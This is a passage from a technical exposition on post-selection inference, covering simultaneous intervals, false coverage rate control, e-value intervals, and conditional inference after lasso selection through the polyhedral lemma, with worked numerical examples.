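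The square root of the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom is a valid constant for any design. Each $t_{j\cdot M}$ is the component of the noise vector along some direction, so it can't exceed the vector's length, and the squared length has that chi-square distribution. Henry Scheffé used this constant to cover all linear combinations of the coefficients, an infinite set of candidates.

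| Variables | Coefficients across all submodels | Constant for an orthogonal design | Scheffé's constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.24 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 2.80 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 3.02 | 5.60 |
| 100 | $6.3 \times 10^{31}$ | 3.47 | 11.15 |

Scheffé's constant grows like $\sqrt{p}$. Berk and colleagues prove that for large $p$ the constant for regression never exceeds $0.866\sqrt{p}$, and they construct a design that needs $0.636\sqrt{p}$. In that design, $p-1$ control variables are uncorrelated with one another, and the variable of interest is almost exactly proportional to their sum. When a model omits a control, the coefficient of interest absorbs that control's noise, so an analyst can omit only the controls whose noise pushes the coefficient upward. Omitting the 27% with the most positive noise produces an error of about $0.636\sqrt{p}$ standard errors.

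Correlation alone doesn't produce such a bad result. When every pair of variables is equally correlated and $p$ is large, the constant is at most about twice its value for orthogonal variables, even as the variables become nearly identical.

The analyst can lower the constant by committing in advance to small models. With 100 variables and at most three in a model, there are 495,100 coefficients, and Bonferroni gives a constant of 5.3, compared with 11.15 for Scheffé. For models of at most $s$ of the $p$ variables, the constant grows no faster than $\sqrt{s\log(p/s)}$. Bachoc, Blanchard and Neuvial (2018), in *On the Post Selection Inference constant under Restricted Isometry Properties*, prove a smaller bound for designs in which any $s$ variables are close to uncorrelated. This bound approaches the rate for orthogonal designs as the correlations shrink.

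For the Boston house price data, with 13 variables and 53,248 coefficients, Kuchibhotla and colleagues report a constant of 3.59, against 4.73 for Scheffé and 4.90 for Bonferroni. The Bonferroni constant is the largest because the method ignores the strong correlations among the estimates. Even 3.59 is well above the 2.77 that corresponds to splitting the data in half. When Kuchibhotla and colleagues dropped the assumption of a correct linear model and used resampling, their constant rose to 4.62.

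Computing the constant is hard because the maximum runs over every submodel. Berk and colleagues could do it for up to about 20 variables. A 2016 method also allows the regression models to be wrong in more general ways, but according to *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Scheffé's constant can be computed without searching the submodels. A sceptical reader who knows how many variables the researchers had available can use it to check a published coefficient, without knowing how many models they tried.

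### The list of candidates has to come first

The proof requires that $\hat{k}$ be one of the $K$ candidates and that the analyst fix those candidates without using the data that will supply the estimates. In regression, the analyst can restrict the candidates in any way that doesn't involve the response, for example by capping the number of variables or excluding predictors too strongly correlated with others.

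The list must contain every candidate the analyst could have chosen, including those left out of the write-up. Suppose an engineer tests 100 equally good prompts, keeps the ten with the best scores and corrects for ten. The reported winner is still the best of 100, so its interval, with a half-width of 2.81 standard errors, covers the true value with probability $0.9975^{100}$, or about 78%.

Adding a candidate after seeing the data can do far more damage. Let the ten candidates be trading strategies whose true average return is zero, each measured with independent noise of standard error 1. After seeing the readings $X_1, \dots, X_{10}$, the analyst adds an eleventh candidate, a portfolio that holds each strategy in proportion to its reading and bets against those with negative readings. If the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to one, the portfolio's standard error would also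 be 1, had the analyst fixed the weights in advance. But its estimated return is

$$\sum_k \frac{X_k}{\sqrt{\sum_i X_i^2}}\,X_k = \sqrt{\sum_k X_k^2},$$

which is never below the best original reading and averages 3.08. The true return is zero. Correcting for eleven candidates gives a half-width of 2.84, and the interval covers zero only 38% of the time.

The correction fails because the analyst could have built a different portfolio for every possible set of readings. The list of candidates must therefore include all portfolios, and Scheffé's constant for ten dimensions, 4.28, covers them all. The portfolio fitted to the readings requires the full constant, so its coverage is exactly 95%. The list can be infinite, as long as the analyst can describe it beforehand and compute how large the error can get anywhere on it. Kuchibhotla and colleagues warn that this breaks down in step-by-step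 modelling, where each step suggests new options and the list can grow without limit, as it can with an optimizer.

### The cost when a few candidates are clearly ahead

Simultaneous intervals are as wide for a candidate that could never win as for the favourite. Suppose an analyst compares 1,000 candidates, and two are so far ahead that no other has a realistic chance of the highest reading. A correction for two candidates would be enough, with a half-width of 2.24, but Bonferroni over all 1,000 gives 4.06, which is 81% wider. The analyst can't simply shorten the list to two after seeing the readings. However, some newer intervals adapt to the gap between candidates by using part of the 5% error allowance to rule out the ones far behind.

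Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, object to the centre of these intervals as well as their width. The Bonferroni, Scheffé and Berk et al. methods all centre the interval on the winner's estimate, which is biased upward, and widen it on both sides to compensate. With ten equally good candidates, the true value lies above the winner's estimate only if all ten estimates are too low, which happens once in 1,024 times, so the upper half of the interval adds almost nothing to its coverage.

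To measure how much width is added by centring the interval on the winner's reading, Perry and colleagues simulated 100 candidates with equal true values, where the analyst adds random noise to the readings before picking the highest. They computed the narrowest interval centred on the winner's reading that reaches a given coverage, which requires knowing the true values. On average, even this ideal interval was wider than one based on data fission with the same selection. The winner's curse is largest when all true values are equal, so the result is weak evidence about cases with a clear leader, where the centre is nearly right and the main problem is excess width.

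Simultaneous coverage does not imply conditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues also tried 90% Bonferroni intervals in the simulation where one candidate has a true value of 4 and the others zero. The intervals covered the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall and practically always when the truly best candidate won, but only 81.1% of the time when another candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues consider this a serious flaw when a government adopts the winning programme, because the interval is least reliable when the government has picked the wrong one.

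## False coverage rate control

Simultaneous coverage treats a single miss among a thousand intervals as a failure, which is stricter than many studies need. A geneticist who reports 40 promising genes out of 20,000 can live with two wrong intervals among the 40. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a criterion for such cases in 2005, the false coverage rate (FCR), which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true value. If the analyst reports $R$ intervals and $V$ of them miss, then

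$$\text{FCR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the analyst reports nothing. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, give the example of a scientist who tests several vaccines and reports only the ordinary 95% intervals that lie entirely above zero. If no vaccine works, every interval she reports is wrong. With ten vaccines and independent errors, she reports at least one interval 22% of the time, so the FCR is 22%. With one vaccine the FCR is only 2.5%, because she usually reports nothing, but any interval she reports is wrong. Morrison and Simon (2017), in *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems*, point out that no method can fix this, because an interval that excludes zero is always wrong when the true effect is zero.

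### The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure

An analyst who reports $R$ of $K$ candidates gives each reported candidate an ordinary interval at level $1 - R\alpha/K$. With ten candidates and $\alpha = 5\%$, the half-width is 2.81 standard errors if the analyst reports one candidate, 2.58 for two, 2.24 for five and 1.96 for all ten.

Yekutieli (2018), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 candidates. A standard test selected the 932 whose estimates were more than 3.11 standard errors from zero. Ordinary 95% intervals missed the true value for 34.6% of the selected candidates, while intervals adjusted to control the false coverage rate missed it for 4.6%. The adjusted intervals have a half-width of 3.50 standard errors, compared with 5.03 for a Bonferroni correction over all 100,000 candidates.

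The level $1 - R\alpha/K$ is not always high enough, because the length of the list can depend on the noise in the reading that put a candidate on it. Weinstein and Yekutieli (2014), in *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control*, give the exact version of the procedure. For each reported candidate $k$, it holds the other readings fixed and varies the reading of $k$ over all values for which the rule would still report $k$. If $R_k$ is the length of the shortest resulting list, the interval for $k$ has level $1 - R_k\alpha/K$.

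If the readings are independent, the proof is short. The actual list is at least as long as $R_k$, so a miss on candidate $k$ adds at most $1/R_k$ to the share of misses. Since $R_k$ depends only on the other readings, it carries no information about the noise in reading $k$, and the interval misses with probability at most $R_k\alpha/K$ whatever $R_k$ is. Each candidate therefore contributes at most

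$$\frac{1}{R_k}\cdot\frac{R_k\,\alpha}{K} = \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

to the FCR, and the $K$ contributions add up to at most $\alpha$.

For many rules, such as reporting the top five or every reading above a threshold, $R_k$ equals $R$. It can be smaller when the rule is to report every candidate within 1.5 standard errors of the highest reading. For example, if only two candidates qualify, with readings of 3.0 and 2.0, then $R_k = 1$ for both, because either one would have been the only candidate reported if its reading had been 10. Their half-widths are therefore 2.81 instead of 2.58.

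The guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence where, roughly, a high reading for one candidate never makes high readings for the others less likely. If the dependence is unknown, or if $R_k$ cannot be computed because the analyst chose informally, the procedure uses the level $1 - R\alpha/(K\ell_K)$, where $\ell_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. This sum is 2.9 for ten candidates and 12.1 for 100,000.

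The sum comes from a worst case. Let $U$ be the error level at which candidate $k$'s interval would just fail to contain its true value, which for an exact interval is uniform between 0 and 1. With a list of length $r$, the interval misses if $U \le r\alpha/(K\ell_K)$, and the miss adds $1/r$ to the share. The worst rule makes the list as short as it can be while the interval still misses. The chance that this shortest length is exactly $r$ is $\alpha/(K\ell_K)$ for every $r$, so candidate $k$ contributes at most

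$$\sum_{r=1}^{K}\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{K\ell_K} = \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Bonferroni intervals also keep the FCR below $\alpha$ for any selection rule and any dependence among the estimates, because the FCR is at most the probability that any interval misses. The harmonic correction gives shorter intervals than Bonferroni only when $R$ exceeds $\ell_K$, which requires reporting at least 3 candidates when $K = 10$ and at least 13 when $K = 100{,}000$.

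### Reporting one candidate, and reporting all of them

If the analyst always reports only the winner, then $R = 1$ and $V$ is 0 or 1, so the FCR is $P(\mu_{\hat k} \notin C)$, or one minus the unconditional coverage. The procedure gives the winner the Bonferroni interval, at level $1-\alpha/K$, so the analyst gains nothing from the weaker criterion.

If the analyst reports all ten candidates, the procedure gives each an ordinary 95% interval. Every interval misses 5% of the time, so the FCR is exactly 5%, whatever the dependence. The interval for the winner that read 3.0 shrinks from 0.19–5.81 to 1.04–4.96, although nobody has learned anything new about that candidate. When all ten true values are equal, the misses fall mostly on the top and bottom of the list:

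| Rank of the reading | Chance that its interval misses |
|---|---|
| Highest | 22.4% |
| Second | 2.5% |
| Third | 0.2% |
| Fourth to seventh | under 0.01% each |
| Eighth | 0.2% |
| Ninth | 2.5% |
| Lowest | 22.4% |

The average is 5%, but readers of the report will mostly care about the first row.

An optimizer that generates its own candidates can also create the padding. Suppose it has ten serious candidates and adds 190 fillers, such as trivial variants of an old candidate, to shorten the interval around the best of the ten. It always reports all the fillers alongside the winner. Then $R = 191$ and $K = 200$, so the winner's half-width is 1.98. If the ten serious candidates are equally good and all errors are independent, the winner's interval misses 21.5% of the time, while the FCR is 4.9%. This follows the rules of the procedure, and the criterion would allow worse, since a report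 with nineteen infinitely wide intervals and a winner's interval that always misses has an FCR of 5%. An optimizer rewarded for a high lower limit on the winner would gain from padding, whether or not anyone intended it.

Goeman and Solari (2022) argue in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* that an analyst who controls the FCR has an incentive to select as many candidates as possible, because selecting more produces both more intervals and narrower ones. They note that when all candidates are selected, the criterion reduces to average coverage over all candidates, which uncorrected intervals already achieve.

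### Coverage at each rank

Morrison and Simon propose rank conditional coverage, the probability that the interval around the $i$-th ranked estimate contains its true value, and require it to be at least $1-\alpha$ at each rank separately. Despite the name, this probability averages over which candidate holds the rank. At rank one it is the unconditional coverage of the winner, so adding filler candidates to the list can't make up for poor coverage there.

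They illustrate the need for it with 1,000 independent estimates whose true values are all zero. Ordinary 90% intervals almost never covered the truth for the 65 most extreme estimates and almost always covered it for the unremarkable ones. Two methods designed to control the FCR among the most extreme 10% showed a similar pattern within that group.

Intervals with the right coverage at every rank also control the FCR for a list of the top $r$, for any $r$ fixed in advance, because the expected share of misses is the average of $r$ miss probabilities that are each at most $\alpha$. These intervals stay the same if the list gets shorter, whereas with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure and 1,000 candidates, a laboratory that reports ten but can follow up only five must increase its half-widths from 3.48 to 3.66 to keep the guarantee for the five. The coverage guarantee at each rank applies only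 to ranks fixed in advance, so it no longer holds if the analyst looks at all the intervals and picks the third because it looks best.

Constructing such intervals requires knowing how the error of the top-ranked estimate is distributed, which depends on the unknown true values. Morrison and Simon estimate this distribution by simulation. They treat the estimates as true values, generate new data from them many times, and record the error at each rank. The simplest version corrects too little because noisy estimates are more spread out than the true values, so the best candidate stands out more in the simulation than in reality. With ten equally good candidates, it estimates the winner's bias as 1.09 standard errors on average, while the true bias is 1.54. Simulating from estimates already adjusted for bias helps.

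In their simulations, coverage was close to 90% at nearly all ranks but fell somewhat short when only a few candidates had real effects. The version that assumes independent errors did very poorly on 100 nearly identical candidates, which were alternative cut-points for a biomarker in a simulated trial, but resampling the participants worked well there. These methods are approximations and, unlike the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, have no proof that holds for every set of true values.

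### E-values and arbitrary selection rules

The harmonic correction is a heavy penalty for not knowing the selection rule, and Xu and colleagues avoid it by using intervals built from e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. According to Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, the term is about five years old, although statisticians had used such quantities for most of a century. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis because, by Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ if the hypothesis is true.

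For a Gaussian reading $X$ with standard error 1 and a proposed true value $\theta$, one e-value is

$$E(\theta) = \tfrac12 e^{\lambda(X-\theta)-\lambda^2/2} + \tfrac12 e^{-\lambda(X-\theta)-\lambda^2/2},$$

where the analyst fixes the positive number $\lambda$ before seeing the data. Each exponential averages exactly 1 when $\theta$ is the true value. The e-confidence interval at level $1-\alpha$ contains every $\theta$ for which $E(\theta) < 1/\alpha$, and by Markov's inequality it excludes the true value with probability at most $\alpha$.

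The procedure of Xu and colleagues, called e-BY, gives each of the $R$ reported candidates an e-confidence interval at level $1 - R\alpha/K$, with no harmonic sum. If candidate $k$'s interval misses, then $E_k(\mu_k) \ge K/(R\alpha)$, so the indicator of a miss (1 if it misses, 0 if not) is at most $E_k(\mu_k)\,R\alpha/K$. Therefore

$$\text{FCR} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ \text{reported}}\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{R\alpha}{K}\,E_k(\mu_k)\right]$$
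$$\le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[E_k(\mu_k)] \le \alpha.$$

The length of the list cancels inside the expectation, so the bound holds however $R$ depends on the noise. It holds for any selection rule, including one that nobody can describe, and for any dependence between readings. An analyst can compute the intervals for one list and switch to another list if they dislike the results. If the analyst chooses $\alpha$ after seeing the data, a weaker guarantee still holds. The share of misses divided by the chosen $\alpha$ is at most 1 on average.

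For Gaussian readings, the e-confidence interval at level $1-\alpha$ has a half-width of about $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\alpha)}$ standard errors if the analyst tuned $\lambda$ to that level in advance. At 95% this is 2.72, which is 39% more than the standard interval's 1.96. The next table compares half-widths in standard errors for an FCR of 5%.

| Reported | Benjamini–Yekutieli, independent readings and a simple rule | Benjamini–Yekutieli, any rule and dependence | Bonferroni | e-BY |
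|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 2.81 | 3.14 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.96 | 2.39 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 2.81 | 3.40 | 4.06 | 3.46 |
| 932 of 100,000 | 3.50 | 4.12 | 5.03 | 4.09 |

For an analyst with Gaussian readings, then, e-BY offers almost nothing over the older assumption-free methods, and for a single winner it is much worse than Bonferroni. It is more useful when the analyst would be using e-confidence intervals anyway. Xu and colleagues list many examples, including intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only that each measurement lie in a known range, such as a score between 0 and 1. For 932 of 100,000 candidates, e-BY makes Hoeffding intervals about 12% shorter than the harmonic correction does. The same reasoning applies to experimenters who stop collecting data when the results look good, since ordinary intervals lose their coverage under such stopping.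 Any ordinary interval can also be converted into an e-confidence interval, and Xu and colleagues show that one such conversion exactly reproduces the harmonic version of the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.

Although e-BY allows any selection rule, an optimizer still has an incentive to pad the set of candidates it reports. If it reports all of 100 equally good candidates, the half-width is 2.72 and the winner's interval misses 28% of the time. Also, each $E_k(\mu_k)$ averages at most 1 only for a candidate defined without looking at the readings, so e-BY would fail for the portfolio fitted to ten trading strategies, just as the correction for eleven candidates did.

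### Candidates that arrive in a stream

All of these procedures need the number of candidates $K$. A company that tests a new drug every week has no fixed $K$, and it must decide each week whether to report an interval. Weinstein and Ramdas (2019), in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*, consider a team that reports a 99% interval whenever a drug's reading exceeds 3. If every drug is a placebo, the team will eventually report an interval, and every interval it reports will miss the true effect of zero.

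In their procedure, LORD-CI, the team sets an error level $\alpha_t$ for week $t$ before seeing that week's reading. The levels must satisfy

$$\sum_{t \le T}\alpha_t \le \alpha\,\max(R_T, 1) \quad\text{for every week } T,$$

where $R_T$ is the number of intervals reported so far. The sum includes the weeks in which the team reports nothing. The expected number of misses is at most the expected sum of the levels, and hence at most $\alpha$ times the expected number of reports (counting at least one). This controls a ratio of two expectations, not the FCR itself. For the FCR, Weinstein and Ramdas require rules under which more reports in the past never make a report today less likely. The rule "report if the reading exceeds 3" qualifies because it ignores the past.

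Suppose the team spreads half of its 5% over all weeks in the shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and holds the other half until its first report. If it has reported nothing before week 52, the half-width that week is 4.44. A report in week 52 releases the other half, which the team spreads over later weeks in the same way, and the half-width in week 53 falls to 2.50. Every further report adds another 5% to the allowance. Reporting something uninteresting therefore narrows the next interval, which again gives the team an incentive to pad its reports.

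Each week's reading must come from fresh data, and the team's rules may depend on which earlier drugs it reported but not on their readings. An optimizer violates both conditions if it builds its next candidate from the scores of earlier ones and measures them all on the same data.

### Several analyses of the same data

Even when each list satisfies the FCR, another reasonable analysis of the same data may produce a different list. Ramdas (2026), in *The stable false discovery rate*, cites a study in which 29 teams analysed the same football data to see whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant association and nine did not. He proposes running several analyses and giving each candidate an allocation $a_k$ between 0 and 1 that reflects how consistently they select it. The stable FCR weights each miss by its allocation:

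$$\text{sFCR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_k a_k\,\mathbf{1}\{\mu_k \notin C_k\}}{\max\big(1, \sum_k a_k\big)}\right].$$

If every allocation is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary FCR. The analyst divides one unit equally among the candidates each analysis reports, then averages these shares across analyses. Suppose one analysis reports candidates 7 and 4 and another reports only candidate 7. The average shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and dividing by the larger gives allocations of 1 and 1/3. Candidate 4's allocation is less than its selection frequency of 1/2 because it appeared only on the longer list. The reported interval for a candidate is the shortest one that contains all of its intervals from the analyses that selected it.

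That combined interval misses only if all the intervals inside it miss, so the stable FCR is at most the average FCR of the separate analyses, however strongly they depend on one another. The analyst has to fix the set of analyses beforehand. Ramdas rules out repeating an analysis until the report looks satisfactory, and an optimizer does something close to that. Any padding in the separate analyses also carries over to the combined report. If each analysis reports all ten candidates with ordinary intervals, every candidate receives an allocation of 1, including one that won by luck.

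## Conditional inference after the lasso

Simultaneous intervals allow for every choice an analyst could have made, while conditional inference allows only for the choice actually made. The analyst uses all the data to choose a candidate, then builds an interval from the distribution of its estimate over the selection event, the set of datasets that lead to the same choice. This requires an exact description of the selection event. For the highest of ten readings, the description is that the chosen reading is higher than the other nine, and for the lasso it is a list of linear inequalities.

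### The winner's reading as a truncated normal

In the ten-candidate example the winner read 3.0 and the runner-up 2.0. Suppose the winner is candidate 7, with true value $\theta$. Among all datasets in which candidate 7 wins and the best of the others reads 2.0, the reading of candidate 7 must exceed 2.0. Its noise is independent of the others, so above that point it still follows its usual bell curve. It therefore has a normal distribution truncated below at 2.0, and the probability that it reads 3.0 or more is

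$$\frac{1-\Phi(3-\theta)}{1-\Phi(2-\theta)}.$$

If $\theta = 0$, this is 5.9%, compared with 0.13% for a candidate chosen in advance. The 95% interval, which contains every $\theta$ for which the probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%, runs from −0.93 to 4.93. The Bonferroni interval started at 0.19, so an analyst who requires conditional coverage can no longer say that the winner is better than zero.

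The calculation holds fixed both the identity of the winner and the runner-up's reading of 2.0. Otherwise the cut-off would be random, and its distribution would depend on the unknown true values of the other nine candidates. Neufeld and colleagues call this step "conditioning on more" and show that it preserves coverage, because an interval that covers the true value 95% of the time for each possible runner-up reading also does so on average over those readings.

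The interval depends heavily on how close the race was. The next table keeps the winner at 3.0 and moves the runner-up.

| Runner-up's reading | 95% conditional interval for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.96 to 4.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 to 4.96 |
| 2.0 | −0.93 to 4.93 |
| 2.5 | −4.5 to 4.8 |
| 2.9 | −33.9 to 4.0 |

With a clear winner, the interval is almost the ordinary one, 1.04 to 4.96. With a runner-up at 2.9, it is too wide to be useful because of the shape of the normal tail. If the true value $\theta$ is far below the cut-off $l$, a reading that exceeds $l$ usually does so by very little, and the excess is roughly exponential with mean $1/(l-\theta)$. The probability of an excess of at least $g$ is then about $e^{-g(l-\theta)}$, which falls to 2.5% when $l - \theta = 3.69/g$. For $g = 0.1$, the lower end of the interval is about 37 standard errors below the cut-off.

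The upper end of the interval moves too. If the runner-up's reading had been 2.99, the interval would run from about −366 to 0.8 and would not contain the winner's reading of 3.0. This happens because a winning reading that barely exceeds the runner-up's is more typical of a poor candidate than of a good one.

### The lasso's choice as a set of linear inequalities

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, extended this reasoning to regression coefficients. Let $y$ be the vector of $n$ responses, with mean $\mu$ and independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $x_1, \dots, x_p$ be the columns of the predictor matrix $X$. The lasso finds the coefficients that minimise

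$$\tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,$$

where the analyst sets the penalty $\lambda$. At the minimum $\hat\beta$, the fit to the data pulls each coefficient away from zero exactly as hard as the penalty pulls it back:

$$x_j^T(y - X\hat\beta) = \lambda\hat s_j.$$

Here $\hat s_j$ is the sign of $\hat\beta_j$ if that coefficient is not zero, and some number between −1 and 1 if it is.

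Now take a particular set of variables $M$ with particular signs $s$, and ask which datasets make the lasso choose them. Write $X_M$ for the columns in $M$. If all the other coefficients are zero, the conditions for the variables in $M$ can be solved directly:

$$\hat\beta_M = (X_M^TX_M)^{-1}(X_M^Ty - \lambda s).$$

The lasso chooses $M$ and $s$ exactly when this solution passes two checks. Each entry of $\hat\beta_M$ must have the sign that $s$ gives it, and each variable left out must satisfy $|x_j^T(y - X_M\hat\beta_M)| < \lambda$. (This assumes a unique lasso solution, which fails only for exact coincidences among the predictors.)

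Since $\hat\beta_M$ is linear in $y$, both checks are linear inequalities in $y$. There is one for each selected variable and two for each variable left out, so there are 16 when the lasso keeps four of ten variables. In matrix form, they are $Ay \le b$. The datasets that satisfy them form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The lasso divides the space of all possible datasets into polyhedra, one for each combination of selected variables and signs.

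### The polyhedral lemma

The target is $\beta_{j\cdot M}$, the submodel coefficient that Berk and colleagues used. It equals $\eta^T\mu$ for a vector $\eta$ that depends only on $X$ and $M$, and its ordinary least-squares estimate is $v = \eta^Ty$. Before selection, $v$ is Gaussian with mean $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ and standard error $\tau = \sigma\|\eta\|$.

The next step splits the data into $v$ and everything else:

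$$y = cv + z, \qquad c = \frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|^2}.$$

The remainder $z$ is uncorrelated with $v$, and for Gaussian data that makes the two independent. Let $a_i$ be the $i$-th row of $A$. The $i$-th inequality becomes

$$(a_i^Tc)\,v \le b_i - a_i^Tz.$$

If $a_i^Tc$ is positive, this is an upper limit on $v$. If it is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives a lower limit. If it is zero, the inequality doesn't restrict $v$ at all. The inequalities together therefore confine $v$ to the range between

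$$V^- = \max_{i:\,a_i^Tc<0}\frac{b_i - a_i^Tz}{a_i^Tc} \quad\text{and}\quad V^+ = \min_{i:\,a_i^Tc>0}\frac{b_i - a_i^Tz}{a_i^Tc}.$$

This is the polyhedral lemma. Both limits depend on the data only through $z$, which is independent of the noise in $v$. Once $z$ is fixed, $v$ is a normal variable truncated to a known range. The best-of-ten example is a special case in which the inequalities require each other reading minus the winner's to be at most zero. There, $z$ consists of the other nine readings, $V^-$ is the runner-up's reading, and there is no upper limit.

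To get an interval, define for each proposed value $\theta$ of the target the distribution function of the truncated normal,

$$F_\theta(v) = \frac{\Phi\big(\tfrac{v-\theta}{\tau}\big) - \Phi\big(\tfrac{V^--\theta}{\tau}\big)}{\Phi\big(\tfrac{V^+-\theta}{\tau}\big) - \Phi\big(\tfrac{V^--\theta}{\tau}\big)}.$$

At the true value of the target, $F_\theta(v)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, as any continuous variable is when put through its own distribution function. Statisticians call it a pivot because its distribution doesn't depend on anything unknown. It lies between 0.025 and 0.975 with probability 95%. Since $F_\theta(v)$ decreases as $\theta$ increases, the values of $\theta$ that keep it in that range form an interval. The lower end solves $F_\theta(v) = 0.975$ and the upper end solves $F_\theta(v) = 0.025$.

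This interval has 95% coverage given the variables, the signs and $z$. Averaging over the signs and $z$ gives 95% coverage given the selected variables alone. Lee and colleagues point out that the false coverage rate (FCR) is therefore at most 5%, because each interval misses at most 5% of the time whatever model the lasso selects. The bound holds even when we count only datasets in which the lasso selects at least one variable, which is more than ordinary FCR control requires.

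### A data example

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a well-known dataset on diabetes progression. They set the penalty at about 190 with a formula based on the estimated noise variance, and the lasso kept four variables: body mass index, blood pressure and two blood measurements labelled S3 and S5. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost identical to the ordinary ones. Intervals from splitting the data in half were $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the ordinary ones, and those of Berk and colleagues were 1.36 times as wide. The conditional intervals were the shortest of the three valid kinds for all four variables.

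S3 was significant with ordinary intervals but not with any of the three valid methods. The example shows that the correction can change a conclusion while barely affecting the results for the strong effects. It can't show that the intervals cover the true coefficients, because those are unknown.

### The four premises

The derivation assumes Gaussian noise, a known variance, a penalty fixed in advance and a fully specified selection rule. Each assumption matters more here than it does for an ordinary interval.

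The conditional interval relies on the noise being Gaussian far into the tail, whereas the ordinary interval relies on this only near the centre, where an average of many measurements is close to Gaussian. In the best-of-ten example, the lower end of −0.93 comes from the ratio of the tail probabilities at 2.9 and 3.9 standard errors above the mean. The lower end of −33.9 comes from the tail 37 standard errors out, where no feasible amount of data could confirm that the noise is Gaussian.

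An error in the variance also affects the conditional interval more than the ordinary one. If the analyst takes the standard error to be 0.8 when it is 1, the lower end of the ordinary interval moves from 1.04 to 1.43, and that of the conditional interval moves from −0.93 to 0.39. Underestimating the standard error by a fifth is therefore enough to make the conditional interval exclude zero. When there are more observations than variables, Lee and colleagues estimate the variance from the residuals of a regression on all the variables, which is valid in large samples as long as $V^-$ and $V^+$ are well apart. A good estimate is harder to get when there are more variables than observations. They cite a result that an overestimate is safe under a further condition, though it widens the intervals.

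Analysts rarely fix the penalty in advance. Most try many values and keep the one that predicts best. An example with one variable shows what goes wrong if they then apply the formulas as though the penalty had been fixed in advance. Suppose the variable's least-squares coefficient is $x$, with standard error 1, and the penalty $\lambda$ is scaled so that the lasso keeps the variable when $|x| > \lambda$. The analyst scores each penalty by Mallows's criterion, which is the residual sum of squares plus 2 for each variable kept. Up to a common constant, dropping the variable scores $x^2$, while keeping it with penalty $\lambda$ scores $\lambda^2 + 2$, which is lowest at $\lambda = 0$. The analyst therefore chooses a penalty of zero when $|x| > \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and otherwise drops the variable.

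With a penalty of zero, the lasso keeps the variable on every dataset, so an analyst who treats the penalty as fixed finds no selection to correct for and reports the ordinary interval. But tuning sets the penalty to zero only when $|x| > 1.41$, so the analyst reports an interval only on those datasets. If the variable has no effect, they make up 15.7% of all datasets. The interval misses the true value when $|x| > 1.96$, which happens on 5% of all datasets, so 32% of the reported intervals miss.

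The correction is easy here because $x^2 > 2$ means $x > 1.41$ or $x < -1.41$, so the analyst can use a normal distribution with the middle removed. Hyun, G'Sell and Tibshirani (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems*, do something similar on a larger scale. They follow the lasso's solutions as the penalty falls, stop by a rule similar to AIC or BIC, and include both the stopping rule and the choice of variables in the polyhedron. Cross-validation is harder to include because it compares sums of squared prediction errors, so the selection event generally has curved boundaries.

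Specialists sometimes skip this step too. The theory behind the intervals in *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani, 2018) takes the penalty as fixed, but the paper illustrates them on prostate cancer data with a penalty of 3.14 chosen by ten-fold cross-validation.

The last premise rules out informal exploration and trained policies, as it does for carving, and each new selection rule needs its own derivation. Researchers have worked out selection events for methods including regression trees, clustering, principal components and the detection of sudden changes in a series. In an example by Hyun and colleagues, a series of 100 points has one true jump, at point 50, and a lasso-type method reports jumps at points 11 and 50. Both are significant under the ordinary test, but only the jump at point 50 is significant under the conditional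 test.

### Why the expected length is infinite

Benjamini and Yekutieli considered conditioning on the selection in 2005 but thought it too conservative. Lee and colleagues replied that it gives reasonable intervals in a wide variety of situations. In *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) then proved that intervals conditional on the selected variables and the signs of their coefficients have infinite expected length. This holds for every set of variables the lasso can select, whatever the true coefficients and the noise variance.

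The proof starts from the fact that conditioning on the signs always bounds the estimate on at least one side. For a single coefficient this follows from the formula for $\hat\beta_M$, in which the lasso coefficient of variable $j$ equals its least-squares coefficient $v$ minus a shift that depends only on $\lambda$, $M$ and $s$. The lasso coefficient must have the selected sign, so $v$ must be greater than the shift if that sign is positive and less than the shift if it is negative.

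Suppose $v$ is close to that limit, at a distance of $g$ standard errors. By the exponential approximation, the lower end of the interval is about $3.69/g$ below the limit and the upper end about $0.03/g$ below it, so the length is about $3.66/g$.

Finally, $v$ lands close to the limit often enough. A truncated normal doesn't thin out as it approaches the point of truncation, so the density of $g$ near zero stays above some positive number $m$. For a small enough $\delta$,

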